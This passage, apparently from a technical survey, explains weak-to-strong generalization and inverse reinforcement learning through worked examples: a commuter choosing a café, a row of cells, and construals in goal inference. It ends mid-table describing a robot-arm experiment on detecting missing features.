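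Xu and colleagues trained learners on the averaged labels of several teachers, which gave a lower loss than a single teacher's labels. They also tried two ways of combining ordinary cross-entropy with its reversed form, which works better when teachers are unsure. In each of 12 comparisons, the better combination was more accurate than ordinary training, by 0.05 to 3.2 percentage points.

### When the gain disappears

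A learner that can copy all of its teacher's errors gains nothing. If the learner in the two-input example could answer each input separately, it would answer 5 and 1, as its teacher did.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a learner that both fit weighted sums of p features. Once the learner has p examples labelled by the teacher, it reproduces the teacher exactly. With fewer, it retains only part of the teacher's model, and it becomes more accurate than the teacher if the part it loses contains more error than truth. Whether this happens depends on the number of examples and on how unequal the features' variances are, and it never happens when the variances are all equal.

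Making the learner larger doesn't prevent this. In a second model, the learner has more capacity than the teacher but still copies it exactly once the learner's capacity and number of examples both exceed p. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which the gain shrank towards zero as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew. More data from the same flawed teacher can therefore make the learner worse. Stopping training early can help, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the OpenAI researchers had to stop early to keep the strong model from overfitting to its weak teacher.

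Whether a language model copies its teacher's error may depend on how often it already makes that error. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested a form of distillation in which the learner produces outputs and the teacher scores them. Learners that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half of the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps, while a learner that never made it didn't pick it up. The threshold was different for another pair of models, but it was also very low.

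The gain can also disappear because the learner is too limited. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) identifies conditions under which the learner gains nothing because its own bias outweighs the teacher's error. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that, in some settings, the learner gains if and only if a certain part of the target is negligible compared with the teacher's error.

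Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put both causes into one equation. It applies to squared error and to a learner that projects the labels onto a linear class, such as all weighted sums of its features:

gain = the part of the teacher's error that the learner can't represent − the part of the target that the learner can't represent.

Suppose the labels for two inputs are 5 and 1, and the learner must give the same answer to both. The gain is 4 − 0 = 4 if the correct answer to both inputs is 2, and 0 − 4 = −4 if the labels are correct.

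The equation also shows why Hara and Hino's result is compatible with the misfit theorem. When a learner imitates its teacher perfectly, the misfit is zero, and both analyses imply that the learner has the same error as the teacher. A learner can recover part of a missing factor only if its hypothesis class excludes the rule that the labels follow.

Suppose a target is x + z, where x and z are independent factors with mean zero and variance one, and the teacher's labels contain only x, so the teacher's error is 1. A learner that can weight the factors separately copies x and also has an error of 1. A learner that must weight them equally learns (x + z)/2, which has a misfit of 0.5 to the labels and a true error of 0.5. It recovers part of z without seeing a label that depends on z, because it can't represent x alone. Earlier training might have a similar effect on a language model if it makes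 the incomplete rule hard to learn, but we can't determine from the labels whether it has.

### What a practitioner can infer from misfit

For yes-or-no rules, the learner's accuracy can differ from the teacher's by at most the misfit. If the learner disagrees with the teacher's labels on 3% of cases, its true error is within three percentage points of the teacher's, whatever hypothesis classes the two use. If the misfit is zero, their errors are equal, but both may be high.

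The misfit can't be used to tell whether the learner is better or worse than its teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the labels and the learner's answers are all identical and the misfit is 1. In one, the learner's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Without correct labels, no method can do better than a coin toss at telling them apart, however much unlabelled data is available. The number of correct labels needed to decide whether there is a gain grows with the inverse square of the gain's size, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many.

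Choosing a teacher by accuracy alone can also go wrong. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the learner's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the learner can represent the largest errors. In their simulations, accuracy was a poor guide to a teacher's value when the teachers' errors had a strong pattern (a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no pattern). They leave open how often this happens with real teachers.

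With yes-or-no labels, a practitioner can find out whether the learner has improved on its teacher by checking only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 1,000 fresh cases, and a trusted expert finds the learner right on 24 and the teacher right on 6. The learner then makes 18 fewer mistakes than the teacher. If the teacher was wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases, the learner is wrong on 82, including 76 on which both give the same wrong answer. To find these shared mistakes, the expert has to check a random sample of the cases on which the two agree and be able to recognise what the teacher missed.

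## Recovering a teacher's goal from behaviour

A teacher sometimes gives no labels and instead does the task while the learner watches. The learner then has to work out what she is trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does this by inferring a reward function from her behaviour. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, just as many rules can fit the same labels. The learner also needs an assumption about how the teacher turns her goal into actions, and that assumption may be wrong.

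### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Suppose a woman leaves her office every evening and either goes straight home or walks to a café, has a coffee and then goes home. The office, the café and her home are *states*, and the moves she can make in each state are *actions*. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action. Her *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. The reward function R scores each step, giving 5 for going straight home, 2 for walking to the café, and 4 for having the coffee and going home.

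Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ is therefore worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂. With γ at 0.9, the café route is worth 2 + 0.9 · 4 = 5.6, more than the 5 for going straight home.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected value. IRL works backwards from the policy to the reward. The reward takes the place of the intended concept, and demonstrations take the place of labelled examples. The link between them is a *behavioural model*, the learner's assumption about how the teacher's policy depends on her reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common models:

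- **Optimality.** The teacher takes only the actions with the highest value.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** She takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistent she is.
- **Maximum causal entropy.** She maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random.

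When β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational commuter goes to the café on 65% of evenings, because the odds of choosing it are e^0.6 to 1.

A learner that will only work where the teacher worked can copy her policy without learning her rewards, but the rewards are more useful when the surroundings change. Suppose the café starts closing on half of all evenings, at random, and she goes straight home from there when it is shut. Choosing the café is now worth only 2 + 0.9 · 0.5 · 4 = 3.8. A learner that knows her rewards can work out that going straight home is now better, while a copy of her old policy still goes to the café. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will drive on city streets.

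### What behaviour leaves open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced IRL in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. The Boltzmann model rules this explanation out for the commuter, because someone with no preference would choose the café half the time instead of 65%. But it can't rule out the next kind of ambiguity.

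Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada had described this ambiguity in 1999 under the name *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, and the factor γ exactly offsets the delay. Over a whole route, these gains and losses cancel except for Φ of the starting state. Since every policy loses that same amount, shaping doesn't change which policy is better.

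The table applies this to the commuter, with Φ at zero for the office and her home.

| | Original reward | Φ(café) = 10 | Φ(café) = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Walk to the café | 2 | 11 | −88 |
| Coffee, then home | 4 | −6 | 104 |
| Value of the café route, γ = 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Value of the café route, γ = 0.89 | 5.56 | 5.66 | 4.56 |

In the first column she likes both the walk and the coffee. In the second she loves the walk and dislikes the coffee, and in the third she hates the walk and loves the coffee. At her actual discount rate of 0.9, she would choose the café on 65% of evenings under all three rewards, so we couldn't distinguish them however many evenings we observed.

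The other ambiguity arises when an action can lead to several states, because the teacher's choice depends only on the average reward over those states. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another leaves her behaviour unchanged if the average stays the same. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be anything. If the café was always open during the demonstrations, the learner cannot tell from her behaviour how much she would mind finding it closed. Skalse and Abate call such changes in reward *S′-redistribution*.

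Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are provably the only ambiguities left if the model is correct and the learner has unlimited data. The optimality model leaves more ambiguity, because optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best. A commuter who always goes to the café might value that route at 5.6 or at 500.

### Harmless in one environment and harmful in another

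Two rewards that differ only by shaping or redistribution rank all policies in the same order as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same, so the learner can use either. Under the optimality model, the rewards that fit the teacher's behaviour share the same best policies but may rank the others differently. This difference matters only if the learner has to fall back on a second-best policy.

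A change in the discount rate can separate rewards that looked identical. In the last row of the table, γ falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, yet the third reward now gives the café route a value of 4.56, below the 5 for going straight home. When the discount rate moves from γ₁ to γ₂, shaping the café by an amount X changes the value of the café route by (γ₁ − γ₂) · X. Because X can be as large as we like, even a tiny change in γ can reverse the preference.

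A small change in the dynamics can do the same. Suppose the café is now closed one evening in a hundred, and the learner has settled on a reward of −1,000 for finding it closed. That reward fits every demonstration, because the café was always open then, but it now lowers the average value of setting out for the café by about 10, so the learner recommends going straight home.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which every outcome does occur in the demonstrations. When an agent on a slippery grid moves "right", it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

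The general result uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when both rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. Whatever behaviour the learner sees, and however slightly the dynamics change, two rewards that fit the behaviour can be arbitrarily close to 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true for any change in the discount rate, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. Both results apply to all three behavioural models.

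These are worst cases, and a learner that prefers small rewards would never choose −1,000. But the demonstrations can't show that this preference is right, just as the emeralds examined so far can't show that "green" is a better predicate than "grue".

Many methods use a convention to pick out a single reward. In Hao and colleagues' method, the learner fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. For the commuter, one such convention would set the rewards for the coffee and the trip home to 0. The walk to the café must then be worth 5.6 to fit her behaviour at γ = 0.9. If γ fell to 0.5, this reward would still favour the café, but under her real reward the café route would be worth 2 + 0.5 · 4 = 4, and she would go straight home. The estimated reward therefore carries over to new conditions only if the convention is true of the teacher.

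Hao and colleagues also study how errors in the estimated reward affect the policy in the new environment. The simplest approach is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations and then treat it as known. If the learner instead solves the equations for both environments together, one kind of estimation error cancels to a first approximation. This reduces the harm from limited data but not the ambiguity.

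### Demonstrations in different environments

Demonstrations in several environments can help identify the right reward, because changing the environment can expose a wrong one. Suppose the learner watches the commuter when the café is always open and again when it closes on half of all evenings. She chooses the café 65% of the time in the first case and 23% in the second. If her β is 1, choosing the café is worth 0.6 more than going straight home in the first case and 1.2 less in the second.

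Write w for the reward of the walk, c for the coffee and the trip home, and h for going straight home. Then

w + 0.9c − h = 0.6 and w + 0.45c − h = −1.2.

Subtracting gives 0.45c = 1.8, so c is 4, and w is 3 less than h. The learner can now reject both shaped rewards in the table. It still can't tell whether w and h are 2 and 5 or 12 and 15, but this never affects her choice at the office. The calculation assumes she values the walk equally whether or not the café is open. Without that assumption, the learner would have one more unknown.

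Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier research found demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant. They ask which environments a learner should choose when each demonstration is hard to obtain. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

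Their learner has a fixed list of environments with known dynamics. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known degree of randomness.

1. In a warm-up phase, it asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is roughly right.
2. For each environment, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to each possible change in the reward. It compares this with what earlier demonstrations have already revealed about the same changes.
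3. It asks for a demonstration where it has most left to learn, updates its estimate, and returns to step 2.

Another evening with the café always open would only improve the learner's estimate of w + 0.9c − h for the commuter. The learner would instead ask for an evening when the café might close, because that would help to separate w from c.

The proof bounds the learner's loss in each environment by the information still to be gained there, multiplied by a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Each demonstration reduces the information left in its own environment and in any other that depends on the same parts of the reward. After the warm-up, the largest amount left therefore falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. With m demonstrations per round, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss in every listed environment is at most

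d⋆ · d/(n · m).

Here d is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can together reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. If the learner kept taking the environments in turn, the number of environments would replace d in the bound. With 100 environments that reveal only five independent aspects of the reward, the bound would be 20 times as high.

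In an environment outside the list, the loss has a second part that more demonstrations don't reduce. It comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any listed environment. Which environments are on the list therefore matters as much as which ones the learner chooses from it.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. In one kind of list, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and in the other, some were near-duplicates while others were unusual. The table shows the largest loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

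| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses environments, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Chooses environments after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method of choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Takes environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learns a reward in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, which qualifies the case for learning a reward. Choosing the environments helped little when the list was evenly varied, but much more when it was uneven, because the learner could skip the near-duplicates.

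The learner saved the most demonstrations when choosing from a list of 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that she doesn't prefer any of the places she can reach. The guarantee requires the warm-up, but the learner did better without it in these tests, so that requirement is evidently too strict. All the tests used simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly. If an expert departs from the model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far she falls short of the optimum.

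### When the learner must also infer how the teacher acts

People make mistakes, so a learner might try to infer both the teacher's goal and the way she pursues it. Call any method of turning rewards into policies a *planner*. The learner observes a policy and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. Stuart Armstrong, whose work on concept extrapolation came later, studied this problem with Sören Mindermann in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They showed that absurd pairs always fit as well as the true one. For a commuter who always goes to the café, three of the possible explanations are these:

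| Planner | Reward | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | R | She prefers the café and gets what she wants |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst action | −R | She prefers to go straight home and always does the opposite |
| Indifferent: acts this way whatever the reward | 0 | She wants nothing and goes to the café anyway |

Demonstrations in other environments don't help to distinguish these rewards, because an anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves in every environment exactly like a rational agent with reward R. The choice of reward matters because a machine that tried to help the commuter by maximising −R would do the worst thing possible by her standards, and one that attributed a reward of zero to her would have no reason to help.

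Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the true explanation by looking for the simplest one. The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest computer program for it. Turning the rational explanation into the anti-rational one takes only a few extra symbols, to replace "highest" with "lowest" and put a minus sign in front of the reward. The indifferent explanation can be built from the shortest program that generates the commuter's behaviour. That program may well calculate the value of each route and choose the higher one, but we can still call the whole program her planner and set her reward to zero. The resulting explanation is hardly any longer than the program. No other explanation can be much shorter, because every planner and reward that fit her behaviour also amount to a program that generates it.

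The true explanation of a real person may be considerably longer, because it has to separate her mistakes from her goals. If she stops at a café on her way to an appointment and arrives late, a learner can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she misjudged the time or cared more about the coffee than about being on time. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that a learner that prefers simpler combinations of planner and reward will always admit degenerate solutions.

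A learner can rule out two of the three explanations by assuming that people usually choose what they want over what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this kind are needed, but argue that a learner can't derive them from behaviour, so someone has to supply them. Even with this assumption, the learner still faces the harder question of which particular actions were mistakes.

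Another reply is that we have evidence besides behaviour, because people also say what they want and regret some of their choices. But speaking is behaviour too, and the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is still easier to defend than a complete theory of human error.

A learner could also study the planner separately, for instance by watching people do tasks whose reward it already knows. According to Skalse and Abate, in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in two steps and met significant practical difficulties. Even without these difficulties, the learner would have to assume that people plan the same way in tasks whose reward it doesn't know.

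*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a much weaker assumption. It requires only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible policy, not a model of how people make mistakes. Suppose two commuters have the same reward, but one always goes straight home and the other always stops at the café. If each falls at most 1 unit short of the best policy, the two routes differ in value by at most 1.

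A new demonstrator never widens the set of rewards that fit, and Kim and colleagues work out when one is certain to shrink it. They scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. If earlier demonstrators tried ten combinations of state and action between them, and a newcomer spends 30% of the discounted time on other combinations, the set is certain to shrink when the newcomer's stated limit is below 0.03. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the learner can come close to the rewards that an optimal demonstrator would have revealed, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal.

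These guarantees depend on the stated limits being correct, because the learner may discard the true reward if a demonstrator makes worse mistakes than the limit allows. A constant reward also fits any set of demonstrators, since every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need further conditions to choose a useful reward from those that fit.

### Which wrong models are harmless

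In practice, most IRL methods assume one of the three standard models, although none of them describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the real teacher can depart from the assumed model before the learner infers the wrong reward. Write f for the assumed model and g for the way the teacher really acts. With enough data, the learner settles on a reward that would produce her observed policy if f were true. The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if four conditions hold:

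1. Whenever f applied to one reward gives the same policy as g applied to another, the two rewards are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
3. The learner would find an equivalent reward if f were correct.
4. f and g are different.

Two rewards can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a strong sense, if they put all policies in the same order. If condition 3 holds, f is robust to g exactly when the teacher always acts as f predicts for some reward equivalent to her own. One can therefore find every mistake that f is robust to by listing the changes that turn a reward into an equivalent one and working out what behaviour f predicts after each change.

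| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the teacher takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Suppose the commuter's β is 1 but the learner assumes it is 2. If she chooses the café route 65% of the time, the learner infers that it is worth 0.3 more than going straight home, instead of 0.6. The learner also halves all other differences in value, so the order of the policies stays the same.

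Now suppose she picks the better route on 70% of evenings, regardless of what is at stake. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β at 1 will always identify the better route. But it will conclude that the better route is always worth 0.85 more to her than the other, whether the choice affects a coffee or her health, so it may rank the other policies incorrectly.

The optimality model tolerates no mistakes because it uses only information about which actions are best. If the teacher's behaviour differs at all from the model's prediction, the learner draws a wrong conclusion about some reward.

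None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount rate or the dynamics. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that however small the mistake, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1. The proof covers any model that potential shaping or S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, so more realistic models may well have the same weakness. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a small mistake of this kind to lead to a nearly correct reward.

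Suppose, for example, that the commuter's discount rate is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner may infer a reward of 5 for going straight home, 94.6 for the walk to the café and −100 for the coffee and the trip home. At 0.89 the café route is worth 5.6, which fits her behaviour. At her real rate it is worth only 4.6, so under this reward she should go straight home.

The learner would still choose the café if it kept its own wrong discount rate and stayed in the same environment. The problem arises when someone treats the reward as a description of what she wants and uses it with a different rate or in a new environment. Such reuse is the main reason for learning a reward. Designers of artificial agents often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate add that it can be hard to tell afterwards which rate an agent used.

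Large errors require rewards that nearly cancel, such as 94.6 and −100, so prior knowledge of the reward can help. In the extreme case where only one step in the environment carries a reward, a mistake about the discount rate doesn't change which policy is judged best.

Another of their results, that no continuous model is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, needs a similar qualification. A teacher who chooses the café on 50.1% of evenings slightly prefers it, but if the learner records 49.9%, it infers the opposite. The proof depends on teachers who are almost indifferent, and a learner can avoid this case if it knows that the teacher's preference has at least some minimum strength.

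All three standard models assume a constant discount rate, but many experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. Someone who discounts this way may plan to go straight home but change her mind when she reaches the café. Skalse and Abate don't analyse hyperbolic discounting separately, but their conditions imply that inference with the Boltzmann model can't always recover the right order of policies from such a person's behaviour.

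Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. Since no model of human behaviour will ever be exact, Skalse and Abate recommend testing a learned reward carefully before relying on it and combining demonstrations with other evidence about what the teacher wants.

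## Recovering a goal when teacher and learner describe the world differently

A learner that can't represent a feature its teacher cares about can misjudge her goal, even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of how she acts. It can then imitate her perfectly by its own measure and still do badly by hers. The mismatch can also be reversed, with the learner knowing something about the teacher's surroundings that she doesn't.

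### Features the learner cannot see

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a teacher whose reward in state s is w\* · φ(s), a weighted sum of features. Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w\* is the teacher's list of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A represents its *worldview*. In the simplest case, A drops some of the features.

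A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. The policy's value is w\* · μ, so a learner that matches the teacher's feature expectations achieves the same value as she does, even without learning her weights. Standard IRL methods can match them, but a learner with a limited worldview can match only Aμ, the part of μ it sees.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with a row of five cells, each its own feature. From left to right, the rewards before scaling are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The best policy is to move to the right-hand end and then alternate between the last two cells.

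A learner that sees only whether it is in the middle cell can't tell the best policy from its mirror image. The mirror image heads for the left-hand end but passes through the middle just as often. The table gives the values for γ = 0.9.

| What the teacher demonstrates | Value | Value of the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the right-hand end, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 6.2 | −6.2 |
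| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 2.1 | −2.1 |

A teacher who demonstrates the best policy may therefore end up with a learner that follows the worst one. If she demonstrates the lesser policy, the result can't be worse than −2.1. However, this helps only in the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to adopt either version, its average result is zero whichever policy she demonstrates.

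### Teaching risk

The learner cannot see a change v in feature expectations when Av = 0. The *teaching risk*, ρ, is the largest increase in reward, w\* · v, that such an unseen change can produce if its length is at most 1.

To calculate the risk in the row of cells, we add up the squared weights of the cells the learner doesn't see, divide by the total for all five cells (2.5), and take the square root.

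| Cells the learner sees | Squared weights it misses | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2.5 | 1 |
| Middle and last | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| First, middle and last | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| All five | 0 | 0 |

Haug and colleagues' main theorem applies to a learner that matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, as far as it can see. The true values of the two policies then differ by less than

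ε/σ + ρ · D.

Here σ measures how faintly the learner sees the changes it can see. It is the smallest factor by which A scales any change that has no invisible part. D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The proof takes three steps:

1. Split the difference between the teacher's and the learner's feature expectations into a visible part and an invisible part.
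2. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, because otherwise the learner would see a difference of at least ε. Since w\* has length 1, this part changes the value by less than ε/σ.
3. The invisible part has length at most D, so by the definition of teaching risk it changes the value by at most ρ · D.

More demonstrations can shrink ε, but they don't affect ρ · D. Only a change in what the learner sees can reduce that term.

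The theorem's bound is fairly tight for the learner that sees only the middle cell. With the weights scaled to length 1, the best policy and its mirror image differ in value by 7.8, and the argument in step 3 bounds this difference at 8.3. But the bound can also be far too loose. A learner that also sees the last cell still has a risk of 0.77, yet it can learn the best policy exactly, because no other policy visits the last cell as often and the learner can match the teacher's visits only by copying her policy.

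Haug and colleagues also found in simulations that the limit was too cautious. They used grids with 100 features and gave the learner random worldviews of every size. As the teaching risk fell, the learner's performance varied less, but it was often good even when the risk was high. This was especially true when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because the learner then needed to recognise only one good place, however far away.

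### Teaching a feature instead of another demonstration

A teacher can lower the risk by giving the learner a new feature, which might mean installing a sensor on a machine or pointing out something for a person to watch for. In each round of Haug and colleagues' algorithm, the teacher picks the feature from a fixed list that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains again on her demonstrations. The list has to be limited, because otherwise she could teach w\* · φ(s) as a single feature, which amounts to telling the learner her reward.

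In the row of five cells, the teacher would start with the two end cells because they have the largest weights. The algorithm made similar choices in a small grid with a few valuable regions and a few obstacles, usually starting with a valuable region or an obstacle.

Haug and colleagues also ran 100 trials on larger grids with 70 teachable features. Their algorithm did consistently better than teaching features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates teaching the learner each remaining feature and picks the one that gives the best performance. That method is much slower, though, and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns.

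With the algorithm based on teaching risk, the teacher needs to know only her own weights and which changes the learner can't see. Knowing the weights is a serious requirement, because people often teach by demonstration when they can't write their weights down. Haug and colleagues hope the approach will eventually help teach people expert knowledge that someone has already expressed as a reward function.

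### When the teacher knows less than the learner

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, consider a learner that sees everything relevant while the person it watches does not. Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food franchise. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know she can get in that way, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes she does know will conclude that she prefers the franchise.

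Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a *construal*. Their learner infers the construal together with the reward. Write ζ for the path it observes, R for the reward and T̃ for the dynamics as the person imagines them. By Bayes' rule,

P(R, T̃ | ζ) is proportional to P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

An ordinary IRL learner uses the true dynamics T in place of T̃ and infers only R.

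For example, suppose the learner watches Alice on three walks. On the first, the bakery is open to the street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the franchise. Assume she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places.

| Alice's favourite | She thinks the building is | Probability of these three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | unlocked | 0.2% |
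| Bakery | locked | 95% |
| Franchise | unlocked | 4.5% |
| Franchise | locked | 5% |

If all four combinations were equally likely at the start, the learner puts the chance that Alice prefers the bakery at 91%. An ordinary learner considers only the two rows in which she knows the building is unlocked, and puts it at 5%. Without the first walk, the learner would have seen only the two walks to the franchise, and even joint inference would have put the chance at 35%, because someone who prefers the franchise would have behaved the same way.

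Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals, which they take from work by Luca Viano and others. Take the policy that the learner infers using the person's construal and the one it infers using the true dynamics. In the real world, the values of these policies differ by at most

γ · R_max/(1 − γ)² · d,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and d measures how far the imagined dynamics are from the real ones. More exactly, d is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the real and imagined probabilities of what happens next.

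This limit is too loose to be useful in Alice's case. Mistaking an open door for a locked one gives d its maximum value of 2, so with γ at 0.9 the limit is 180 times R_max. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 times R_max, because any policy's total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10 times R_max. At this discount rate, the limit is informative only if the person's beliefs about what will happen are off by less than about 11 percentage points.

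Simulations on three small grids provide evidence that real losses occur. Each grid had a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks, some with passages called notches. Some simulated walkers knew about the notches, while others treated every block as solid. Both learners did well with walkers who knew about the notches. They differed on a walker who treated the blocks as solid and preferred pink, but reached it on only one of the three grids because the other two required using a notch. The joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the ordinary learner inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow.

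Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. In that difficult case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the ordinary learner's, but four cases are too few to give the difference much weight. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when it is suggested to them, but it doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

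The learner in these simulations had only two construals to compare, and the researchers had chosen the one feature that walkers might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features. A learner that allows for every possible false belief can attribute almost any behaviour to some such belief, which again makes it hard to tell a person's goals from her mistakes.

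### Noticing that a feature is missing

A learner that lacks one of the teacher's features may notice from her behaviour that something is wrong. In the row of five cells, the learner that sees only the middle cell can't explain why the teacher crosses it from left to right and never returns. If that cell had positive weight, she should stay near it, and if it had negative weight, she should avoid crossing it, so her behaviour looks like a mistake either way.

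*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) turns this observation into a test. The robot uses a form of the Boltzmann model, in which β measures how consistently a person acts on her goal. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the weights on its features. If β is low under every set of weights, Bobu and colleagues take this as a sign that none of them explains the person's behavior.

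Suppose the robot compares the person's path with 1,500 possible ones. When β is zero, every path has a probability of 1 in 1,500, whatever the weights. When β is high, most of the probability goes to the paths that score well under the weights. If the person's path scores badly under every set of weights, its probability at high β is far below 1 in 1,500, so the robot infers that β is low. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the robot keeps the norm of the weight vector fixed to make values of β comparable.

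An experiment tested this with a robot arm that moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand in four situations.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, for 10 of 12 people |
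| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some people, a confident but wrong belief that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but right after all twelve |

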